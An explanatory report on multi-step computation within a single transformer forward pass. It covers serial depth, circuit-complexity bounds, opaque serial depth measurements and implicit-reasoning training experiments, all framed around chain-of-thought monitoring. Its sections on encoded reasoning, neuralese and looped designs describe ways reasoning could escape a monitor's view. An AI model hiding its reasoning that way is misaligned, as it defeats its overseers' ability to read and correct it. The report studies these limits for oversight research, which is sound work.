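# Multi-step computation inside a single forward pass of a transformer

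## What happens in one forward pass, and what counts as a hidden step

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Given a text, it predicts what comes next. Many problems people give these models take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Models often write out the steps before answering, but they can also do some steps internally and write only the answer. It is then hard to tell from outside how many steps they did internally, if any. This matters for AI safety because developers supervise their models partly by reading the models' written reasoning.

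To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, one adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles that to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. The numbers 21 and 42 are intermediate values, results needed on the way to the answer. Each operation after the first depends on the previous result, so the three operations form a chain. The length of the longest such chain in a problem is its serial depth, which is three here.

A model that shows its working might write "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49". Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. The same model can also give a no-CoT answer, which contains no reasoning text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the internal activity of Claude models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the output.

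### From the prompt to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The prompt above has about a dozen tokens, and each token's place in the text is called its position. For each token, the network first looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Some frontier models have more than 100 layers.

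Each layer has two parts. Attention collects information from the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and then a small network called an MLP works on the current position alone. Each part adds its result to the vector at the current position, which is called the residual stream. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), the MLP's part is h ← h + MLP(h), where h is that vector. Because layers add to h rather than replace it, a number that one layer computes can stay available to later layers. The vector starts out encoding little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer it contains what the network needs to predict the next token.

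The network multiplies the top vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the program that runs the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in such a prediction. The program then appends the new token to the text and runs the network on the longer text. This loop continues until the network produces a token that marks the end (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

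When the model writes out its working, the pass that produces "42" starts from a text that already contains "21", so each pass has to do only a small piece of arithmetic. If it has to answer at once, it must do all three operations in a single pass, between the bottom layer and the top one.

### Up the layers and along the text

Information moves up through the layers at each position, and attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. It never moves to an earlier position, and within a pass it never moves to a lower layer.

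The second restriction is that a result can be used only in layers after the one that produced it, even at later positions in the text. Suppose that at the closing bracket the number 21 is ready after layer 20 (the layer numbers here are invented). Attention in layer 21 can bring it to the later "2" or "=", but layers 1 to 20 at those positions cannot use it. If doubling a number takes another ten layers, then 42 is ready after layer 30 at the earliest, whichever position does the doubling. A computation can move through several positions, but each stage still takes additional layers.

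When a model generates text one token at a time, the early layers at each new position cannot use the late-layer results from earlier positions, even though those results are stored in memory in the KV cache. This seems wasteful, but the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that the restriction allows faster training. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for all positions at the same time, then layer 2, and so on. If the early layers at one position needed late-layer results from the position before, each position would have to wait for the previous one to finish, and most of the speed advantage over older designs would be lost.

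A model can get around the restriction by writing an intermediate result as a token. Once "21" is in the text, it enters the first layer at a new position and can be processed by every layer. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* concludes that a network with n layers gets only n layers of processing, whatever path the data takes, unless a meaningful token carries a result back to the start. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written chain of thought to a note to self that takes a calculation further than a single pass could. A separate theoretical literature addresses how many dependent steps fit into n layers.

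### Two meanings of "a single forward pass"

Writers on this subject use "a single forward pass" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it means the computation at the one position that yields the answer, which in the example is the column of layers above the "=". In the wide sense, it means everything the network computes at all positions of the prompt before it writes any reasoning tokens. The wide sense still describes one run of the network, because each layer processes all positions of a finished prompt in parallel.

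A commenter on the same forum post used two tasks to show why the difference matters. In one, a model gets a list of cities (Paris, Washington DC, London and so on) and has to say which country the second city is in. The model has probably looked up each city's country while processing the list, so the final position only has to pick one out. In the other, the model has to list the top capitals by country size in its head and name the 23rd. The prompt contains nothing for the earlier positions to prepare, and the commenter expected models to do much worse, although the serial depth is small.

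In the running example, the text contains everything needed for 21 by the time the bracket closes and everything needed for 42 by the time the "2" arrives, so only the last addition has to wait for the 7. The earlier positions provide more room for computation but no extra serial depth, because the doubling still has to happen in higher layers than the first addition.

Behavioural tests, which score a model's immediate answer to a question, measure a single pass in the wide sense. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 test of an OpenAI model, is typical. Its instructions forbid planning and scratch work and tell the model to "emit the final answer as the very first token" of its reply, and the usage records showed no hidden reasoning tokens. The model could still use every position of the prompt. The test included 31 benchmarks with short answers and six with longer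 ones. Those six do not measure a single pass in either sense, because the model runs a new pass for every token of the answer and each token feeds into the next pass.

Some experiments add filler tokens, which carry no information about the solution, to make room for more hidden steps in the wide sense. The filler gives the network more positions but no more layers. *Reading Between the Dots* found that attention in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, routes the question through the filler positions to the answer. Examining only the last position would miss any computation done at the filler positions.

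Reading a model's internal activity can give evidence closer to the narrow sense, and researchers often read the last position because only it has access to the entire prompt. In the running example, *Verbalizable Representations* finds that 21, 42 and 49 become prominent there at successively later layers. This does not show where the arithmetic took place, since attention may have copied an already computed 21 from the closing bracket. To test for the narrow sense, an experimenter has to intervene at the last position alone. Many interventions, including most in that study, change the vectors at all positions, so they give evidence about the wide sense.

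### What resembles a hidden step

A hidden step occurs when the network computes an intermediate value and uses it in a further operation without outputting it. Hidden serial reasoning is a sequence of hidden steps in which each depends on the one before. A correct answer is poor evidence of hidden serial reasoning, because several other processes also produce correct answers without visible working.

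The most common alternative explanation is recall. Singh, Le and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, pose the problem as a choice between latent reasoning and pattern completion. The problem is most acute for two-hop questions, which require finding one unstated fact before the answer. "When was Obama's wife born?" requires her name and then her date of birth, but if a page in the training data puts "Obama's wife" right next to the date, the model may need only one look-up. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models (training them further) in a controlled setting where a correct answer is definitive evidence that the model combined two facts internally. Another method is to use random material invented for the test, which no model can have memorised. A third is to change the suspected intermediate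 value inside the network and see whether the answer changes to match.

Recall can be part of a multi-step computation, though. A model that has seen "4 + 17 = 21" in training may well retrieve the 21 from memory, but if it then doubles the 21, it has still taken two steps. The doubt concerns cases where the model retrieves the final answer in one step.

To evaluate (4 + 17) + (9 + 6), a network can add both pairs in parallel, in the same layers, because neither sum depends on the other. A pass can contain an enormous amount of this parallel calculation and have very little serial depth. The total amount of computation in a model, or the number of positions it has available, is therefore a poor guide to how long a chain of dependent steps it can complete.

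A model might also reason in its visible text by choosing words that pass on an intermediate value a human reader would miss. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy written because safety researchers kept misunderstanding each other, calls this encoded reasoning and distinguishes it from important steps that exist only in the network's activations. Encoded text is fed back into the first layer like any other text, so it can support a chain of any length, whereas steps that stay inside a pass have to fit into its layers. The remedies also differ, because a monitor could in principle find a code in the transcript but not a value that never left the activations.

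Finally, some architectures feed internal vectors back as input. In one version, a vector from one position replaces the written token as input to the next. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) surveys this work under the name latent chain of thought. Such a model can keep computing indefinitely without writing a token, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take in sequence. In the other version, the looped transformer, the vectors pass through the same block of layers several times before the model outputs a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra works this way, and calls what circulates in the loop "neuralese".

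That use of the word is too broad, because the taxonomy reserves it for reasoning of arbitrary depth, and a loop that runs a fixed number of times has a fixed depth. Running 22 layers twice gives 44 layers of processing per pass, and the model can still write a chain of thought afterwards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. According to Hashim, he said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, whatever Astra does without writing is still computation in a forward pass of limited depth, which is the subject of this report. However, results from Astra may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

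### Where the question came from

Interest in unwritten steps began after writing steps out was found to improve models' answers. According to Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, getting a model to write "let me think step by step" before a maths problem raised its accuracy from around 20% to over 80%. This was odd because the words added no new facts, and it raised the question of what models do when they write nothing out. One suspicion was that the extra tokens helped by giving the network more room to compute, whatever they meant. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 forum post, tested this and found that filler tokens mostly didn't help.

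A second forum experiment, *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* by the forum user meemi and Olli Järviniemi, tested how much computation a model can do at one token position. They wanted to know because plans for supervising AI systems look worse if a model can do vast amounts of computation out of sight. They gave a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 either one problem made of dependent steps or two such problems at once, and required a single number as the answer. If the model managed six steps on one problem and five on each of two, for example, its total would rise from six to ten, which would suggest parallel work.

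One of their tasks used a random table that maps each number from 1 to 30 to another number in that range, and the model had to apply the table k times to a given number. After fine-tuning on 900 examples, it could do this for k up to 6, with accuracy falling as k grew, but did no better than a trivial baseline from 7 on. It did far worse when it had to apply two tables and add the results, even after the experimenters cut the tables to six numbers. It almost always succeeded with one application of each table but never with two. On word problems about piles of rocks, which alternated addition and multiplication, the model learned chains of five operations for one pile. For two piles, it managed three operations on one and one on the other, and may have had slight success with three and two. It easily added about 50 numbers, which suggests that it uses a different method for calculations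 that can be done in any order.

Järviniemi and meemi found no evidence of parallel reasoning in these tasks, and they were right to call the results preliminary. A commenter doubted that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained the whole model. If it didn't, the failures might reflect the limits of the service more than those of transformers. The experimenters had also tried putting 50 worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, and the model did even worse. This doesn't answer the objection, because full fine-tuning might have taught the model more than either method. They tried to fully fine-tune open models but didn't have the hardware.

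The test was meant to study one token position, but the model could start on the problem while processing the prompt. In the sample prompt, the question comes before the table, and the model can keep a running total of rocks sentence by sentence. The result of five or six steps therefore applies to a forward pass in the wide sense. It also comes from an old model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered look-up chains of up to ten steps without error.

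## What theory says about how many steps fit

GPT-6 Astra may have done its ten look-ups in fewer than ten stages of processing, because many apparent chains can be reduced to shorter ones. The number of layers limits how many stages a pass can contain, while the minimum needed depends on the structure of the problem.

### Why a longer text does not lengthen the path

Each layer of a transformer computes the vector at a position from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. Information can move from the first token of a long prompt to the last in a single step, but each step goes up exactly one layer. In a network of L layers, every path from the prompt to the answer therefore has L steps, regardless of the prompt's length.

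Older recurrent networks have no such limit, because a vector at one position feeds into the same layer at the next position. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain that a path through a recurrent network can go right, to the next token, without going up a layer. With L layers and a text of T tokens, a path can therefore have about L + T steps.

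In a transformer, information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through a written token. With t tokens written before the answer, the longest path through a network of L layers has (t + 1) × L layer steps. In a 32-layer network, 100 tokens raise the limit from 32 to 3,232. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the "effective depth" of the transformer. A written token carries much less information than an internal vector, though. Google's open model Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits, whereas each internal vector has 1,152 numbers.

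The argument depends on how the network is wired, and some looped transformers are wired differently. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), the forum user MBaert pointed to Huginn, a published design that can save memory by letting later passes through the loop overwrite what earlier passes stored. With ten passes and five storage slots, pass 6 overwrites the slot of pass 1. The first pass at the next token can then read a result from the sixth pass at the token before. Information has moved from a later pass to an earlier one without becoming text, so the longest path grows with the length of the text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra shares memory this way. A commenter thought that the company's public statements about Astra's depth would border on lies if it did.

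### Seven additions in three rounds

Adding 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 8 one after another takes seven additions, and each after the first needs the previous result. Adding them in pairs gives 8, 9, 5 and 14 in the first round, 17 and 19 in the second, and 36 in the third, so the seven additions take only three rounds. Each round halves the count, so n numbers need log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which is ten for a thousand numbers and twenty for a million. This works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result. GPT-3.5 may have computed its long sums this way.

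In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, moving the brackets changes the answer, but combining operations before their input is available can still save a round. "Double, then add 7" is the single rule 2x + 7. One part of a network could form that rule while another adds 4 and 17, and the next round would apply the rule to 21, so the three dependent steps would take two rounds. In general, applying ax + b and then cx + d gives acx + (bc + d), another rule of the same form. A chain of a thousand additions and multiplications can therefore be combined in about ten rounds, with more arithmetic in each.

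A chain of look-ups can also be done in fewer sequential steps. Take a table that maps each number from 1 to 30 to another. Looking up every entry in the same table gives a new table that jumps two steps at a time, and doing the same to the new table gives one that jumps four. Ten look-ups then take four rounds. Each round requires 30 look-ups instead of one, but a network that does many things in parallel might be able to handle that. A correct answer to a ten-link chain could therefore come from only four dependent stages. This doesn't show that Astra or any other model uses the method, but because the serial depth of a problem depends on the method, counting the steps a person would take can overstate what the network had to do in sequence.

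Some chains seem impossible to fold this way. Suppose the task is to compute the output of a large circuit of logic gates, each taking its inputs from two earlier gates. Merging two gates gives a rule with three inputs, and merging more gates adds more inputs, so the rules soon become too big to write down. Theorists believe no method shortens all such problems, because otherwise every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time would also have a fast parallel solution.

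### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists state these ideas in terms of circuits. A circuit is a loop-free wiring diagram of simple gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Since one circuit handles inputs of only one length, theorists study families with a circuit for every length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the classes below, size may grow like n², n³ or any other polynomial in n, but not like 2ⁿ.

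NC1 is the class of problems that such families can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each and depth proportional to log n. The pairwise addition above has this structure. TC0 allows more powerful gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least k of them are 1, but as n grows, its circuits can only get wider, not deeper. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can do the counting in logarithmic depth. Most theorists expect that NC1 contains problems outside TC0.

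Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. They assumed that the precision of its internal numbers grows as log n for a text of n tokens, which is enough to store a position in the text but too little to pack a whole long text into one vector. Roughly, each layer computes sums, products and comparisons in parallel, and circuits with counting gates can do all of these in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and they suspect that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit. If TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve all systems of linear equations in one pass.

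Feng and colleagues applied this to arithmetic expressions built from numbers, brackets and the four basic operations, working modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, they showed that for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on vector size, there is an expression length at which no log-precision transformer can answer every case correctly without written steps. They proved this by showing that evaluating these expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. With written steps, a transformer with five layers and constant width can evaluate expressions of any length by repeatedly rewriting the expression with one more operation carried out. A single pass is limited by its depth rather than by the total computation, which is small for these expressions.

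*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a constant number of bits per number, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a weaker class that lacks TC0's counting gates. AC0 is known to be smaller than TC0, so some problems are provably out of reach without relying on a conjecture. One is computing the combined effect of a long list of permutations (reorderings) of five objects. With T written tokens, the same kind of transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, but if the number of tokens grows only as log n, they add nothing. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) had similarly shown, under other assumptions, that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, while a number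 proportional to the input length adds more.

The phrase "inherently serial" in Li and colleagues' title is slightly too strong. Combining permutations is associative, so n of them can be combined in pairs in about log n rounds, though this is hard to do in a constant number of rounds. In their experiments, a single layer was enough to learn parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), even though parity is a textbook example of a problem outside AC0. A constant-precision transformer must fail at parity on long enough strings, but the strings they tested were evidently too short to reach that limit.

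Whether TC0 and NC1 differ appears to be still open in early December 2026. Theorists have known since 2019 that a modest-looking improvement to existing bounds on circuit size would prove them different, but nobody seems to have achieved it. The question may be settled soon. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes specialists working through OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in complexity theory. If TC0 and NC1 are equal, Feng and colleagues' impossibility result loses its premise, but Li and colleagues' limit on permutations still holds.

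### How far a few more layers go

All these results hold the number of layers fixed while the input grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the number of layers grow too, but only as fast as log n, where n is the number of symbols in the input. They studied how transformers recognise regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol acts as a table that maps the machine's old state to its new one, so the tables can be combined in pairs like the look-up chains above. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up.

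By the same formula, a network with 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) So a fixed network that can't solve a problem for arbitrarily long strings may still solve it at every length anyone would try.

They also proved that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The transformer first finds all pairs joined by one link, then all pairs within two links, then within four, and so on. This result is further from practice because it requires n³ blank padding tokens, or about two million for 128 points. It also requires some attention to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

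More width is a poor substitute for more layers. A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if the size of its vectors or the number of padding tokens grows polynomially with the input. Logarithmic depth is also not enough to evaluate arbitrary circuits or solve linear equations, unless every polynomial-time problem has a fast parallel solution.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth kept at least 95% accuracy. That length doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the theory. When they kept six layers and doubled the width instead, the length grew by only about seven symbols.

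The trained models also did much better than the formula guarantees. On the line fitted to the results, 24 layers correspond to sequences of roughly 310 permutations, while the general construction guarantees only 16 at that depth. The lengths in the theorem are therefore a lower bound, and a well-trained network may go well beyond them. But these models learned a single task from an enormous number of examples. A language model has to use the same layers for everything else it does, so it probably fits fewer steps into them on any one task.

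### Opaque serial depth

Theorems about growth don't give a number for a particular model, and counting layers is a rough measure because designers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed counting elementary operations instead. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They treat all the forward passes used to produce an answer as one large circuit, and mark the points where a person can read the contents, such as the prompt and the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that passes through no other marked point, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise a huge table of precomputed answers would make every network look shallow.

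Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but counting the sequential steps in a correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps. In a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one for a multiplication and one for a non-linear function. The second takes 4 because it also has to add four numbers. The output takes 3 because it multiplies and adds but applies no non-linear function, so the total is 9.

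For the Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the same procedure gives bounds from 4,490 for the smallest, with about a billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Text length has little effect. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations. Putting parameters in parallel parts instead of layers keeps the depth down. An automatic count gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its sub-networks for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token.

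The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, so each layer accounts for about 170 of these operations. Most of them are rounds of addition inside matrix multiplications, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of reasoning steps. The total also depends partly on what counts as one operation, so depth figures are comparable only if they were computed by the same rules. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety group Redwood Research, bounded the same model's depth at 1,954. It counts any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, which merges several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' operations into one.

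For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens. Only the number of layers counts in full, since width and text length enter through their logarithms. By these rules, no open model that writes a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. If past trends continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, which means doubling every three to four years. Looping the whole network k times would multiply the depth by k at once, and feeding its vectors back as input for 1,000 steps would multiply it by 1,000.

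The measure sometimes counts depth that can't support much reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalising routine adds 12,200 operations to the count, although each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition.

The choice of which points count as readable makes a much bigger difference. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is at most 23,571 if what passes between the revisions counts as readable, and 608,016 if it doesn't. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a bound of 21,235. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice largely to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues base it on how developers built and trained the model. Under their rule, tokens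 count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or vectors with no such origin. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during later training still counts as readable. They chose this rule so that a company can work out the depth before training a model, but as a result a low figure doesn't guarantee legible reasoning.

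### Short calculations in a network of many layers

The impossibility theorems have little bearing on the calculations in this report. Feng and colleagues prove that for any given network, some expression is too long, but they don't show how long it has to be. Merrill and Sabharwal made the same reservation in 2022, noting that their results don't rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when the input is short. An expression with three operations is very short, and a network with 32 or 100 layers has many layers for each operation.

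Short problems also allow shortcuts. If the four numbers in an expression like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 are all below 20, there are at most 160,000 combinations, and a wide enough network could in principle store all the answers and look up the right one in a single step. Depth theory therefore can't show that a model that solves such a problem has computed any intermediate values.

The path-length limit holds for short inputs too, but it is only a maximum. A network needs some layers to work out what the prompt asks for and others to settle on the output, and a single multiplication may take several layers. Training also determines how well a network uses its depth. MBaert gave OpenAI models random chains of arithmetic and made them answer without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra handled chains about seven times as long as GPT-4, although OpenAI puts their depths within a factor of two. MBaert later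 found that Astra could get some of the answers by statistical tricks without doing every step, and wrote new versions of the problems that block the most obvious tricks. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still beat the others by roughly a factor of three.

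## Training experiments: when models learn to keep the steps inside

Whether a model learns to use its layers to compute several steps without writing them out depends on its training. Most experiments on this train small models on a single task, so that researchers can choose every training example and exclude the test answers.

### Removing the written steps

One way to train a model to work internally is to teach it written steps and then remove them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a complicated version, in which a helper network learned to predict the internal vectors of a model that reasoned in writing. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced this with a simpler method, stepwise internalisation, which worked much better.

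To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the partial results 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. It writes all numbers backwards, units first, which makes the digits easier to predict. The experimenters then continue training the model while deleting the working from every training example, starting with the first token. They remove eight tokens in each pass through the data until nothing is left between the question and the answer.

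The experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and 808,000 multiplication problems for each length of number. Writing out the full working for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens. By the end of training, the model wrote none of it and got 99% of the products right. When trained only on questions and answers, it got 0% right on nine-digit numbers and 29% on four-digit numbers.

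The method is fragile. In tests with seven-digit numbers, training failed when the experimenters removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, and accuracy was much worse when they deleted the working from the end instead of the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question but has only a few positions left for the last ones. With nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, yet one succeeded and the other failed. With eleven-digit numbers, the model never learned to do without written steps entirely.

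Stepwise internalisation also helped less on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Mistral 7B, an open model, solved 51% of them after the procedure, compared with 38% after direct training and 68% with written steps. The smaller Phi-3 3.8B solved only 31% after the procedure, compared with 28% after direct training and 74% with written steps.

In the multiplication experiment, the model learned to do a lot of calculation without writing it down, but the calculation may not be very deep. The result is not evidence of a chain of 246 hidden steps, because the answer takes up to 18 forward passes, one for each digit, and most of the work can happen in parallel. None of the 81 single-digit products depends on another, and multiplication belongs to the constant-depth class TC0.

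### How a two-layer model multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest network in which stepwise internalisation still worked and analysed its internal workings. The network has two layers, each with four attention heads, which fetch information from other positions. After training with this method on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems, it solved all 1,000 test problems. With direct training, the same network got about 1% right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

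The calculation is easiest to follow on 12 × 34. The units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3, plus the carried 1, which is 4. The numbers 8, 10 and 4 are running sums, and each contains both the digit to write and the amount to carry. If a and b are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the running sum for column k is

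ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The digit to write is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10.

In the successful network, each first-layer head mostly attends to one digit from each number. Attention can only add vectors together, so the head's output is a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which is enough to identify the pair and therefore its product. Different positions store different pairs. For example, when the network writes the third digit, second-layer heads fetch the pairs it needs from those positions. Some of these are the positions of answer digits that the network has already written, so it does part of the calculation after it has started writing the answer.

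This network is wide and shallow. It forms the products in the first layer and adds them in the second. It can't pass a running sum to the next digit internally, because the sum appears only in the top layer. It therefore has to fetch the products from the lower columns again to work out the carry.

Bai and colleagues could read the running sums from the successful network's second layer with a linear formula, far more accurately than from the directly trained network. They also changed single digits of the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The successful network responded to all the digits that matter, but in the directly trained one, many of the question digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not.

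The directly trained network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in between. Middle digits depend on the most products. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck in a solution that ignored some of these products and that no small change to the weights could improve.

To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer network directly again, but with an extra target. They attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and penalised the network whenever the readout missed the running sum. The network then reached 99% accuracy. They describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought. The network saw no written working, but the running sums are intermediate values, so it still got help with the steps.

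The title of their paper is too strong, since transformers can learn multiplication from answers alone with suitable training data. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit numbers, and a version of GPT-2 Small that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. Both were trained on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from the notation instead, because writing the digits in one line separates numbers that have to be combined. With a grid layout, a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeatedly combining neighbouring cells.

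### Two facts and a long delay

Unlike multiplication, which requires only knowledge of arithmetic, two-hop questions require the model to find facts stored in its weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all the single facts, of the type "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of the combined facts that follow from them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They tested the model on combined facts it had never seen.

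After 14,000 training steps, the model fit over 99% of the training data, but its test accuracy had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and test accuracy rose slowly, becoming almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. In this run, 38,000 single facts also appeared in combinations, with 7.2 combined facts for each, or about 274,000 in total. Memorising everything requires storing about 312,000 facts, while looking up one fact and then another requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 76,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training includes a small penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

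If this is right, the model should switch sooner when there are more combined facts to memorise, and it did. With 18 combined facts for each single one, it reached 96.7% on the test before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the invented world while keeping that ratio fixed made little difference.

The internal activity also fits the explanation. In the trained model, the first five layers find the linking entity (Michelle in the example) and the last three use it to find the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the vector holding the linking entity with one from a different question, the prediction often changed. This effect was very weak at the start of the delay and grew during it, so the model probably memorised at first and built the second look-up later.

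The model never learned to combine facts that it had only seen on their own. Wang and colleagues had kept 5% of the single facts out of all combinations in training, and accuracy on questions about these was still zero after two million steps. The second look-up happens in the upper layers, but nothing in training had led the model to store these facts there. The model did learn to compare two entities, for example by age, even when it had never used the facts about them in a comparison during training. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

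Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data and raised two-hop accuracy from near zero to 100% on facts that were never combined in training. They used the same type of model on a smaller world of 200 entities. The new training data included each fact twice, once as usual and once with a placeholder token in front, which moved it to the position that the second fact has in a two-hop question.

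Repeating the held-out facts in the new format worked only if the facts that did appear in combinations were also in that format. Without any two-hop examples, the model did not learn to combine facts at all. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the new facts to a second look-up that the model has already learned.

Another solution is a looped transformer, in which both look-ups can use the same stored copy of a fact. Wang and colleagues found that this helped somewhat, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) extends the approach to longer chains of facts. Most language models don't have this design.

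An ordinary transformer needs much more training data to learn longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With 500 entities and 20 relations, the model needed 20,000 questions to learn two hops, 200,000 for three and two million for four. For both three and four hops, accuracy was below 7% with half the required number of questions, so doubling the data took the model from learning almost nothing to learning almost everything.

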